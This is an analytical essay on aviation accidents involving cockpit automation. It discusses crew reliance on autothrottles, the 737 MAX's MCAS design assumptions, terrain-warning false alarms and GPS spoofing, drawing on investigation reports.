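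The Board had also commissioned a study of the crew from the human-factors researcher Sidney Dekker. His *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009) divided the 100 seconds of falling speed into two parts. For the first 70 seconds, the speed fell as the crew intended. In the last 30, it should have stopped falling, and the crew had to notice that it had not. A pilot who glanced at the speed every 15 seconds would have seen it falling as intended four or five times, and would then have had two chances to see that it was too low.

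The captain had close to 11,000 hours on the 737. Dekker also drew on NASA research by Berman and Reed to explain why such long experience might not help. Most of the faults that 737 pilots practise come with a warning light, and a handbook lists the steps for each light. Pilots who have flown only the 737 for years may find it hard to imagine a fault without a warning light.

If that is what happened, it was an omission error, because no alert warned the crew of the problem and the speed display contradicted their assumption. But during those seconds the crew was also working through the landing checklist, and the third pilot was passing a message to the cabin. All three pilots died, so nobody could ask them whether they had trusted the autothrottle or had simply been busy.

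The Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing and regulators to consider an audible low-speed warning. Dekker criticised advice from the manufacturer that, as he saw it, told crews to distrust the automation and watch it more closely. That advice left in place a design in which one faulty sensor could idle the engines. An audible warning would at least give pilots something to notice, but they could also come to take its silence to mean that their speed was safe, as they had relied on the silence of altitude alerters.

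### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Boeing 777 from Seoul approached San Francisco in clear weather. As on the Turkish flight, the pilot flying was training on the aircraft type and the pilot monitoring was his instructor.

The aircraft was too high. The pilot flying selected a mode that made the autopilot start a climb, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the throttles where the pilot has set them and does not control speed. The FMA showed the change.

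On the 777, the autothrottle returns to controlling speed when the autopilot and both pilots' flight directors are off. According to the NTSB, crews had a common but informal practice of switching both flight directors off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on, which the manuals did not mention. On this approach, that practice might have saved the flight by incidentally restoring speed control. The pilot flying called for the flight director to be turned off, but the two switches were never off at the same moment, so the autothrottle stayed in HOLD.

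At 500 feet the speed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots, but the throttles were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute. Neither pilot made the required callout at that height. About 20 seconds later, at 90 feet and 110 knots, the instructor said "speed" and added thrust, but the aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent, unintended deactivation of speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and late decision to go around. It listed the complexity of the automation, and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate descriptions of it, as contributing factors. The board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014).

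Asiana acknowledged that its pilots had failed to maintain the airspeed. But according to GBH's *NTSB* (2014), the airline argued that they had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so. This defence is also the best evidence of an omission error. The pilots survived, and their airline said they had expected the automation to protect the speed, when the speed reading would have shown that it was not doing so.

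In both accidents, the speed was supposed to fall until it reached the target, and the crew then had to notice that it was still falling. The pilot best placed to notice was also teaching in each case. Better knowledge of the modes might have warned either crew to expect trouble, but neither crew needed it to see that they were flying too slowly.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising over the Atlantic at night with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the computers detected that the readings disagreed, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode without the usual stall protection.

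The speed readings were wrong for 29 seconds on the left display and for about a minute at most on the right. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute while losing speed. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft left the range in which it could fly normally. The flight would probably have continued safely if the pilots had held a suitable pitch and thrust until correct readings returned.

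The crew alerting system displayed several messages, but none clearly indicated that the airspeeds disagreed. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the main stall warning. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. When the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, the system treated its other readings as invalid and silenced the warning while the aircraft was still stalled, which could mislead the pilots.

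French investigators attributed the crash to the crew's control inputs and their failure to use the procedure for unreliable airspeed or recognise the stall. The co-pilots had never practised that procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. The investigators also blamed surprise, confusing displays, and an industry that had not learned from earlier cases of blocked probes.

The automation had returned control to these pilots, and they did not act on a correct warning, so it would make little sense to say that they trusted the automation too much. The accident fits automation dependency in the sense that the pilots were poorly prepared to take over, and the remedy for that is practice in taking over.

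The pilot's possible reliance on the flight director resembles a commission error. Its guidance disappeared and returned several times, and sometimes directed him to raise the nose. The investigators thought he might have followed it without checking it against anything else. The procedure for unreliable airspeed required crews to switch the flight director off to prevent this. But the pilot never said what he was following, and he may have raised the nose because he feared flying too fast.

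### Judging reliance after a crash

Investigators who look for overreliance already know which reading mattered. Dekker distinguished information that was available in the cockpit from information that a busy crew could realistically have noticed. On flight 1951, the word "RETARD" was displayed for well over a minute. It stands out to an investigator who knows about the faulty altimeter, but to the crew it was one ordinary label among many, and it described what they wanted the throttles to do.

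A finding of overreliance is more convincing when evidence other than the crash supports it. The crew's own account provided that support for Asiana 214. For Turkish 1951, the best substitute would be a comparison with other crews who had the same fault. Boeing had discussed two incidents in 2004 in which the autothrottle entered the landing mode too early, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet, and Turkish Airlines had two comparable incidents shortly before the accident. Those crews presumably noticed in time, perhaps because they were more watchful or because idle thrust looked out of place on their approaches.

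Nobody could make that comparison properly, because pilots rarely reported the fault. Turkish Airlines received 550 safety reports from flight crews in 2008, and none mentioned a radio altimeter. Boeing relied partly on reports to judge how often the problem occurred, so the underreporting also affected its estimate of the risk.

Investigators can also direct attention towards the crew by what they leave out. In January 2020 the New York Times reported, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that the Dutch Safety Board had excluded or played down criticism of Boeing after objections from an American team that included the company. The Board published Dekker's study the following day, according to *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing*. In its 2010 report, the Board did say that Boeing could reasonably have recognised the danger and should have told pilots.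 But its main conclusion listed the crew's failures and the controller's instructions alongside the faulty altimeter, and did not mention Boeing's decisions.

### The 2013 working group

The FAA and an industry safety team asked the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group to study how crews manage an aircraft's path and energy, with both current and planned equipment. The group studied accidents, incidents and normal flights, and interviewed manufacturers, airlines and training organisations. According to NBAA (2014), its 34 members produced 29 findings and 18 recommendations.

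The most publicized figures came from a draft. In 2011 the Associated Press reported that the group had examined 46 accidents and major incidents. Pilots had trouble flying by hand or made mistakes with the automated controls in more than 60% of the accidents and 30% of the major incidents.

That figure combines two different problems. The Air France pilots had trouble flying by hand, while the Asiana crew misunderstood a mode. More hand flying might have helped the first crew, but the second needed to know what HOLD did and to watch the speed. An airline cannot tell from the combined figure how to divide its training time. Neither problem necessarily involves trusting the automation too much, since a pilot who distrusts a system can still make mistakes with it, such as entering the wrong altitude.

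The final report covered only 26 accidents, so 60% would be about 16. If the group chose those accidents because they involved control of the flight path, a high share of flight-path errors is to be expected. The figure is better evidence that such errors recur across different crews and aircraft than of how large the danger is.

### Complacency as an explanation

Dekker had objected to the term "complacency" before he studied the Turkish crew. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), he and Erik Hollnagel took up the doubt that Wiener had raised in 1981. They argued that researchers often explain one broad term by substituting another, and that a better explanation would break a crew's behaviour into smaller, measurable parts.

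They also argued that such claims are nearly impossible to disprove. If the Turkish crew had been talking about football, an investigator could have called that complacency. If they had been silent, he could have said that trust in the autopilot had made them passive, and if they had been busy with the checklist, that they had felt free to leave the speed to the autothrottle. Because the term would fit all of these cases, it does not help explain what happened.

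Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that researchers had defined and measured such concepts separately from the outcomes they were meant to explain, and that the concepts predicted performance in many experiments. Complacency can be measured by comparing how many failures people miss with and without an automated aid, or by counting how often they look at the aid. The 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and his colleagues would have disproved the claim about complacency if constant reliability had made no difference to how many failures people missed.

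The reply works for experiments but is much weaker for accident investigations, because investigators seldom know how often a pilot looked at the speed and have no agreed figure for how often he should have. Moray's demand for such a standard applies to investigations too. Without one, an investigator can establish that nobody reacted to the falling speed, but calling the crew "complacent" adds a judgment about their habits that the recorder data do not support.

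Dekker's alternative, "automation surprise", could also become a label for any crew that noticed a problem late. Dekker avoids this by explaining what the crew expected, when the aircraft stopped meeting that expectation, and what else they were doing. But if investigators may never say that a crew should have checked the speed, it is hard to see what they could recommend to other crews. They can say it without assuming that the crew was careless. A late turn onto the approach is a good reason to postpone other tasks and watch the speed, whether or not the Turkish pilots had reason to think of this at the time.

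### The 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes shifted the dispute from what pilots fail to check to what designers expect pilots to do. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to raise the nose when it was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the tailplane to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used only one sensor at a time and could act again five seconds after a pilot had corrected it, and no display showed that it was active.

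On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX read about 21 degrees too high after take-off from Jakarta. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, the displays showed that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

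KNKT listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, the reliance on a single sensor, and the absence of MCAS from the manuals and training. According to Molloy's summary in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), KNKT concluded that Boeing set off a chain of events that would not have ended in disaster without other failures, including a wrongly calibrated sensor and poor records of the aircraft's earlier faults.

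An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people. The Lion Air crew had not been told that MCAS existed, but before the Ethiopian crash Boeing had advised airlines that crews could stop it by switching off the electric motor that moves the tailplane. The Ethiopian crew did this, but the thrust was still at its take-off setting and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tailplane's control wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

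Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to "uncommanded" MCAS inputs, according to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023). The French investigation bureau, the BEA, agreed about the role of MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew, Flightradar24 reported. It thought the crew's "inadequate actions" before MCAS first activated had contributed, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. The NTSB had similar objections and took the unusual step of publishing them after the Ethiopians left them out of the final report (NTSB, 2022).

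Neither crew showed automation bias towards MCAS, because both fought it. The closest thing to an omission error was the Ethiopian crew's failure to reduce thrust as the speed rose. That happened while the captain's column was shaking and the displays disagreed, so it is weak evidence of how those pilots treated automation on a normal flight.

### What designers assumed pilots would do

The US NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had judged that MCAS was safe. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and correct it promptly, if necessary by cutting power to the tailplane motor. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the sensor failure behind it. That failure also shook the control column and set off other alerts, so the accident crews had to deal with several problems at once that the test pilots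 had not faced.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* noted that federal guidance assumed pilots would react within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. MCAS moved the tailplane at about 0.27 degrees a second, so after four seconds a pilot had about 1.1 degrees to undo. After a little over nine seconds, he had 2.5 degrees to undo, the most MCAS would command at one time, and MCAS could then activate again.

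The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert a failure might set off, and regulators to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, saw a gap between how pilots were assumed to respond when the MAX was certified and how real crews responded when several alarms went off together. He stressed that the board had not analysed the accident pilots' actions, so its criticism of the assumptions is not a finding that the crews performed well.

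Boeing had relied on a similar assumption before Turkish 1951. After the 2004 incidents, it concluded from statistics and simulator tests that an early switch to the landing mode was not a safety problem, partly because pilots would have enough warning to intervene. Dekker called the Turkish crash a "sentinel event" that nobody took seriously, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *2009 airliner crash probe only told half story*. Boeing rejected the comparison, telling the New York Times that the accidents involved "fundamentally different system inputs and phases of flight", as quoted in NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch Safety Board to downplay tech faults* (2020). The systems did differ, since one idled the engines and the other moved the tailplane, but Boeing's reply does not address the point that in both cases one bad sensor could endanger the aircraft and the safety case depended on the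 crew noticing in time.

Dekker and David Woods developed this argument in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024). They described MCAS as automation that could act on its own, had great power over the aircraft and gave the crew little information about what it was doing. Woods and Nadine Sarter had warned about that combination in the 1990s. Dekker and Woods attributed the MAX crashes to designers and managers who disregarded well-established findings, and argued that describing the crashes as pilot error repeats the mistake.

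The strongest evidence against blaming the design alone comes from the evening before the Lion Air crash, when different pilots met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the tailplane motor and landed safely. The accident was therefore avoidable. But that crew had help from a third pilot in the cockpit, which a manufacturer cannot count on, and MCAS pushed the nose down several times before they switched off the motor. The design put both crews in danger, even if their performance can explain why only one flight survived.

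John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked on safety at Delta and Airbus, thought the Ethiopians had missed other lessons by concentrating on Boeing. He had a point, because airlines can train pilots to reduce thrust when the speed is rising, even though they cannot redesign the aircraft. The danger is that a manufacturer may treat such training as a reason not to change the design.

### Later findings of reliance

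Investigators continued to cite reliance on automation after the dispute over the MAX, including in the United Arab Emirates' 2020 final report on an Emirates Boeing 777 that crashed at Dubai in August 2016. The aircraft touched down far along the runway, and the crew decided to go around. The captain pressed the switch that normally commands go-around thrust, but that switch does not work once the wheels are on the ground. The engines stayed at idle, and the aircraft climbed briefly before sinking back onto the runway. All 300 people on board survived, but a firefighter died.

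The investigators listed the crew's reliance on automation, together with a lack of training in go-arounds after touchdown, as a contributing factor. The case fits an omission error well. The pilots expected the autothrottle to add thrust. When it did not, they received no alert, but the engine instruments showed the lack of thrust. They relied on the autothrottle because they had practised go-arounds in which the switch worked and had not been trained for one in which it did not.

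Indonesia's investigators were more cautious about Sriwijaya Air 182, a Boeing 737-500 that crashed into the Java Sea in January 2021 with 62 people on board. In their 2022 report, they said automation complacency and confirmation bias might have reduced the crew's monitoring. During the climb, the autothrottle should have reduced thrust on both engines, but the right throttle stuck and only the left one moved back. The difference in thrust pulled the aircraft to the left while the autopilot tried to turn it right, much as uneven thrust had affected the China Airlines 747 in 1985.

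The word "might" was appropriate because the flight recorder preserved the positions of the throttles, which moved steadily apart, but not where either pilot was looking. The investigators could show that the crew had time to notice the problem and did not correct it. To show that the pilots had checked less than the autothrottle's record warranted, the investigators would have needed to know how often the pilots looked at the throttles and engine gauges, and what they knew about the aircraft's earlier autothrottle faults. A cockpit camera could supply part of that evidence. The NTSB has recommended such cameras for years, but pilots' unions have opposed them.

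## Terrain warnings, false alarms and satellite-navigation interference, 1974 to 2026

Some crews have flown into high ground while a working terrain warning system sounded "pull up". This happened partly because the first such systems gave so many unneeded warnings that pilots learned to check before they reacted.

### Measuring the ground directly below

In December 1974 the FAA ordered US airlines to fit their large jets with a ground proximity warning system (GPWS). Its main sensor was the radio altimeter, which detects only the ground directly below. IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019), which uses data from the manufacturer Honeywell, lists the basic situations that trigger an alert: descending too fast near the ground, closing too quickly on rising terrain, losing height after take-off, flying low without the landing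 gear or flaps set, and dropping below the glideslope.

A jet flying level at 240 knots covers about 405 feet a second. If it is 1,500 feet above the ground and the terrain starts to rise by one foot in ten, the radio altimeter reading falls by about 40 feet a second, and the aircraft will hit the slope in 37 seconds. That is enough time for the system to detect the trend and sound a warning. But if the ground stays flat and then rises in a cliff, the reading stays at 1,500 feet until the aircraft has almost reached the cliff.

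The same method produces nuisance alerts. When an aircraft approaches a hill that it will clear by several hundred feet, its readings fall in the same way for a few seconds, so the system may warn of a collision. False alerts come from bad data, such as a radio altimeter reading that is far too low.

Designers could reduce nuisance alerts by delaying the warning, but this would use up time the crew needed to climb. The UK Civil Aviation Authority wanted a warning at least 20 seconds before impact, but accepted less where 20 seconds would cause too many nuisance alerts. It thought less than ten seconds could often be inadequate, though five might be enough on final approach, where crews can react quickly.

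### The delayed response

In its early years, GPWS gave unneeded terrain warnings on as many as one approach in ten, according to the Boeing paper "The Delayed Response Syndrome". The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-81-19 and -20*, a 1981 letter to the FAA, summarised Boeing's findings. Pilots normally respond to a critical warning in one to four seconds, but flight and voice recorders showed that they took five to 15 seconds or more to respond to the GPWS warning "pull up".

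Boeing gave two reasons. Pilots had got used to checking the warning against their instruments or the view outside, and some training manoeuvres set the system off, which further damaged its credibility. Most warnings also came while a radar controller was directing the aircraft, so the crew had to accept that the controller might have put them in danger.

The NTSB thought two crashes supported this account. Near Pensacola, Florida, in May 1978, the crew of a Boeing 727 barely changed their descent while the warning sounded for nine seconds. The flight engineer then switched it off, mistakenly believing that someone had told him to, and the aircraft hit the water. On Tenerife in April 1980, another 727 hit a mountain ridge five seconds after the warning began. The pilot had applied full thrust and reversed his turn but had not climbed.

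Only the Pensacola accident is good evidence that a crew was slow to respond to a warning. The Tenerife pilot acted within the five seconds he had, but chose the wrong manoeuvre. The NTSB calculated that a climb begun at the first warning would have cleared the ridge, but this calculation allowed no time for a normal reaction. IATA later noted that warnings in the last five seconds leave too little time to respond.

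The NTSB also examined the procedures of 12 airlines. Eight required an immediate pull-up, but only five of those explained how to fly it. One airline let crews skip the pull-up if the warning was clearly a malfunction or there was clearly no danger. The NTSB said conditioned responses are generally unacceptable in a cockpit, but made an exception for the pull-up. It wanted crews to apply full thrust and climb at once unless they could instantly see they were clear of the ground.

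### A map and a position

The newer terrain warning system (TAWS, or EGPWS in Honeywell's version) keeps the radio altimeter and adds a digital map of the world's terrain, obstacles and runways. The computer projects the aircraft's path forward from its current position, usually obtained from satellites, and compares that path with the map. It can therefore warn about a cliff ahead while the ground below is still flat. Pilots can also display the terrain on a screen.

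Satellite data also made the older warnings more reliable. EGPWS can combine satellite altitude with other measurements, so a wrongly set altimeter or very cold air does not distort its altitude reading. Of the alerts for closing too fast on terrain, 98% came from aircraft with older software, without satellite positioning or without this altitude calculation. That percentage also depends on how many such aircraft there were, so it does not measure the improvement, but IATA reports that newer equipment had a much lower risk of unwanted alerts.

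However, the map introduced new errors. In Honeywell's records, about 44% of map-based alerts occurred because the destination runway was missing from the database, often because the airline had not installed the latest version. Another 13% occurred because the flight management system had the wrong position for the aircraft, and 12% occurred when pilots were manoeuvring close to terrain they could see. Only about 2% came from premature descents or flight towards terrain or an obstacle.

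Don Bateman, the Honeywell engineer who led development of these systems, thought even one false alert was too many. "It hurts us, the credibility of the warning," he told FlightGlobal.

### How pilots respond

Yasuo Ishihara, a Honeywell engineer, analysed the company's data from more than 18 million flights between 1997 and 2012, and Darby (2012) summarised the analysis in *À la Mode*. When pilots responded, they most often did so within two seconds, much faster than the times in the Boeing paper. They responded about as fast, and about as often, to a mild "terrain, terrain" as to "terrain, pull up". Ishihara had expected a stronger reaction to "terrain, pull up".

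These figures do not show that the delayed response had disappeared. The recording stopped ten seconds after each alert, so a pilot who took 15 seconds would have counted as not responding. Ishihara also counted any rise of the nose by more than 1.4 degrees as a response, far less than an emergency climb requires. The data did not include the weather or time of day, so many of the pilots who did nothing may have been looking at the terrain in daylight, when procedures allowed them to continue.

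The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Avoidance of Controlled Flight into Terrain (CFIT)* (2007) used airlines' flight recordings from April 2005 to March 2006. It identified 54 "hard" warnings, which require a pull-up, and judged 12 of them genuine. In all 12 cases the crew reacted well within the expected time. This is encouraging, but 12 cases are too few to rule out an occasional slow response.

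The authority also said that false and nuisance warnings were about seven times as common as genuine ones. The ratio among the 54 recorded warnings was only 3.5 to one, so the higher figure presumably draws on the pilots' reports that the authority also examined. It feared that frequent unneeded warnings would eventually make crews slower to respond. It suggested a simulator exercise in which pilots fly towards a hill in clear weather and wait for "pull up", to see how late the warning comes.

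### Airblue 202

On 28 July 2010 an Airblue Airbus A321 from Karachi flew into the Margalla Hills near Islamabad, killing all 152 people on board. The captain had to approach one end of the runway and then circle, in poor visibility, to land from the other. Pakistan's investigators, whose report Albright quotes, found that he had planned an unauthorised route for the circling and had the first officer enter it in the flight management system. He then descended to a selected altitude of 2,300 feet, below the 2,510-foot minimum.

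The first "terrain ahead" caution sounded 70 seconds before impact. The first officer told the captain to turn left. When he mentioned the terrain again, the captain said they were turning left, but they were not. The captain was turning the heading knob while the autopilot was still following the programmed route, so the knob changed only the selected heading.

With 40 seconds left, the autopilot began following the selected heading. By then the captain had turned the knob from about 307 degrees all the way round to 086, so the autopilot took the shorter way, which was now to the right, towards the hills. "Pull up" warnings continued until the end, and the first officer repeated them, saying "Sir pull up, sir."

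The investigators blamed procedural violations and failure to heed the warnings. But the captain's answer suggests he believed there was terrain ahead and thought a turn would avoid it. In this he resembles the pilots at MIT who turned away from an intruder instead of following the TCAS command. If he had climbed at the first "pull up", his confusion about the autopilot would have mattered much less.

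Albright puts more weight on how the captain treated the first officer. The captain quizzed and belittled him at intervals for about an hour after take-off, and the investigators thought this was why he did not challenge the captain. There is also some doubt about the investigation. Farooq (2012), in *Airblue crash*, reports that ICAO experts who had re-examined the crash said in November 2012 that Pakistan's aviation authority had withheld vital information.

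### Mount Salak

On 9 May 2012 a Sukhoi airliner took off from Jakarta to demonstrate the aircraft to potential customers, one of whom sat in the cockpit. The KNKT investigation found that the crew's charts had little information about the mountains to the south. While descending to 6,000 feet, the captain began a full circle to lose height. Partway round, when the aircraft was facing flat ground, he showed his guest the terrain display and remarked that there was no terrain problem at that moment. The guest replied, "Ya, it's flat."

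The captain was steering the aircraft in a circle by turning the heading knob a little at a time. He stopped turning it while he talked about fuel consumption, and the aircraft flew straight through cloud towards Mount Salak.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 38 | "Terrain ahead, pull up" sounds, followed by six warnings of "avoid terrain" |
| 35 | The second pilot asks, "What is that?" |
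| 28 | The captain switches the terrain system off and suggests a database problem |
| 14 | Last moment at which a recovery could have succeeded, according to simulator tests |
| 7 | A landing-gear warning sounds because the ground is less than 800 feet below |
| 0 | The aircraft hits a ridge with a slope of about 85 degrees |

All 45 people on board died. The terrain map gave the crew more warning time, since a system that measured only the height directly below the aircraft might have given its first warning about seven seconds before impact.

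The captain's suspicion had some basis. Database faults caused more than half of the map-based alerts in Honeywell's records, although this aircraft had another company's system. But the most common fault, a missing runway, causes alerts close to landing, and the Sukhoi was 28 nautical miles from the beacon at its airport. The minimum altitude at that distance was 13,200 feet, and he was at 6,000. A captain who knew that should have taken a terrain warning very seriously, even if the database was often wrong elsewhere.

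Switching the system off also removed the red area marking the mountain from both pilots' displays. The captain lost the evidence that could have shown him his mistake during the 14 seconds when he could still have climbed.

KNKT thought that the earlier look at the display may have helped convince him that the whole area was flat. If so, he took an empty screen as reassurance about places it did not cover, then dismissed a valid warning from the same equipment a little over two minutes later.

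### Why most warnings can be false

Pilots can receive mostly unneeded warnings even from a very accurate system, because real danger is so rare. Let *r* be the number of flights in a million that are about to hit terrain, *s* the share of those on which the system sounds a warning, and *f* the number of unneeded warnings per million flights. The chance that a given warning is real is

*rs*/(*rs* + *f*)

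The UK authority expected about 26 hard warnings per million flights. If one in eight is genuine, that is roughly three genuine warnings and 23 unneeded ones. If *r* is 3, *f* is 23 and the system warns 99% of the flights in danger, only 11% of its warnings are genuine, even though it gives no warning on more than 99.99% of safe flights.

The first row of the table shows this case. In the others, only the number of unneeded warnings changes.

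| Unneeded warnings per million flights | Chance that a warning is real |
|---|---|
| 23 | 1 in 9 |
| 230 | 1 in 78 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 340 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,400 |

Pilots can be wrong to ignore a warning even when it is almost certainly false. If ignoring a real warning always ends in a crash and obeying it never does, then even in the last row, obeying every warning is safer unless the pull-ups themselves cause an equally bad accident more than once in every 3,400 pull-ups.

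The averages also obscure large differences between situations. A terrain warning at 35,000 feet is always false, because no mountain is that high. In cloud below the minimum altitude, the chance that a warning is real is far higher than any figure in the table. But a pilot who has heard twenty false warnings in cruise may, out of habit, disbelieve one during an approach at night.

### Jamming and spoofing since 2023

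Jamming drowns out the signals from navigation satellites, leaving the aircraft without a satellite position. Spoofing replaces the real signals with false ones, so the receiver calculates a wrong position, altitude or time. If the false position is among mountains and the false altitude is low, the terrain warning system may sound "pull up" in an aircraft cruising safely over the sea.

Airlines began to notice a marked increase in interference in August 2023, especially near conflict zones, according to CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the trade body for air traffic control providers. The interference was not aimed at civil aircraft. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), to which 950 people contributed, estimated that about 300 flights a day were spoofed in the first half of 2024 and 1,500 a day by late summer. Its count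 of 41,000 flights between 15 July and 15 August averages closer to 1,300 a day. The Wall Street Journal (2024) reported more than 1,100 a day in August, up from a few dozen in February.

Only some of the spoofed flights counted above get a false terrain warning. The best figures on warnings come from one unnamed control centre, which received 2,021 reports of interference in the first seven months of 2024. Controllers there recorded 36 terrain alerts and eight climbs that crews had not coordinated with them. The true numbers were probably higher, because the centre counted only what its controllers reported.

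If one in 100 of the 41,000 spoofed flights had received a false "pull up" warning, there would have been about 410 false warnings in a month. At three dangerous flights per million, the same traffic would produce a real warning about once every eight months. The one-in-100 rate is an assumption, but even at a tenth of that rate there would have been about 41 false warnings a month.

OPSGROUP called the degraded terrain warnings its greatest safety concern and described an "increasing normalization of risk". Some aircraft had warnings from cruise to landing. The system could also keep malfunctioning after the satellite signals returned. About 70% of the 1,997 crew members who answered its survey rated their safety concern as very high or extreme, though worried pilots were probably more likely to answer. Aviation officials told the Journal that spoofing had disrupted some flights but had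 not posed major safety risks.

False terrain warnings continued into 2025. That August, the RNT Foundation's *PULL UP, PULL UP!” yet again* described an airliner that spent a week on the ground after one. The foundation, which campaigns for more robust navigation systems, said interference was undoubtedly the cause.

Crews also continued to receive genuine warnings. Late at night on 20 September 2025, an Air Arabia A320 took off from Catania, in Sicily, and came close to the sea before continuing safely to Jordan. A "pull up" warning sounded as it neared the water, according to preliminary information in the BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A320 registered CN-NML operated by Air Arabia*.

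### Obey, check or inhibit

SKYbrary's *Response to a "PULL UP" Warning*, an aviation safety encyclopedia entry still online in September 2026, gives the standard advice that pilots should respond instinctively and never assume the warning might be false. IATA and Honeywell tell crews flying at night or in cloud not to delay their response to diagnose the warning. In daylight and clear weather, crews should correct the flight path until the alert stops or they are sure it is safe.

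SKYbrary's confidence in the terrain warning system depends on an up-to-date database and accurate position data, but spoofing corrupts the position data. OPSGROUP therefore advises crews to switch off the look-ahead function in cruise if their airline has an approved procedure for doing so. It adds that, contrary to a common belief, setting the flight management system to ignore satellite data does not protect the terrain system, which still receives the data.

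At a workshop in Abuja, IATA recommended that airlines keep the terrain system activated at all times and use satellites as its source of position. Advice to switch off the look-ahead function only partly conflicts with this, because the older radio-altimeter warnings keep working, but it leaves the crew with roughly the protection of the 1970s. A crew that forgets to turn the function back on before descending may take the lack of warnings to mean that the path is clear. Even with the function back on, the receiver can appear normal while it still holds false data, and the system would then check the terrain in the wrong place.

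By late 2026 pilots were therefore working with both kinds of advice, each of which protects against a different error. A crew that pulls up in cruise because of a false warning, when the altimeters show that no mountain could be near, makes a commission error and may climb into the path of another aircraft. OPSGROUP notes that TCAS does not issue its usual resolution advisories during a terrain escape, so the crew loses that protection after leaving its assigned altitude. Some false warnings also lead to go-arounds from around 4,000 feet, which pilots rarely practise. But a crew trained to question warnings may dismiss a real one, as the Sukhoi captain did.

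An airline could reduce the conflict by deciding beforehand where crews may check a terrain warning, so that they don't have to judge the warning itself in the moment. It could let them disregard the warning above the published minimum altitude for the area. Below that altitude, they would have to climb immediately unless they could clearly see the ground. This rule would have required the captains at Islamabad and Mount Salak to climb, but not a crew whose satellite navigation was spoofed at 35,000 feet.

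The rule would still cause unnecessary go-arounds on approaches near spoofed areas. More seriously, crews can apply it only if they know which area they are in, and the displays in a spoofed aircraft may show the wrong one. They would need to get their position from ground beacons or a radar controller. At the control centre that OPSGROUP studied, controllers had already had to steer 382 aircraft that could no longer navigate by themselves.
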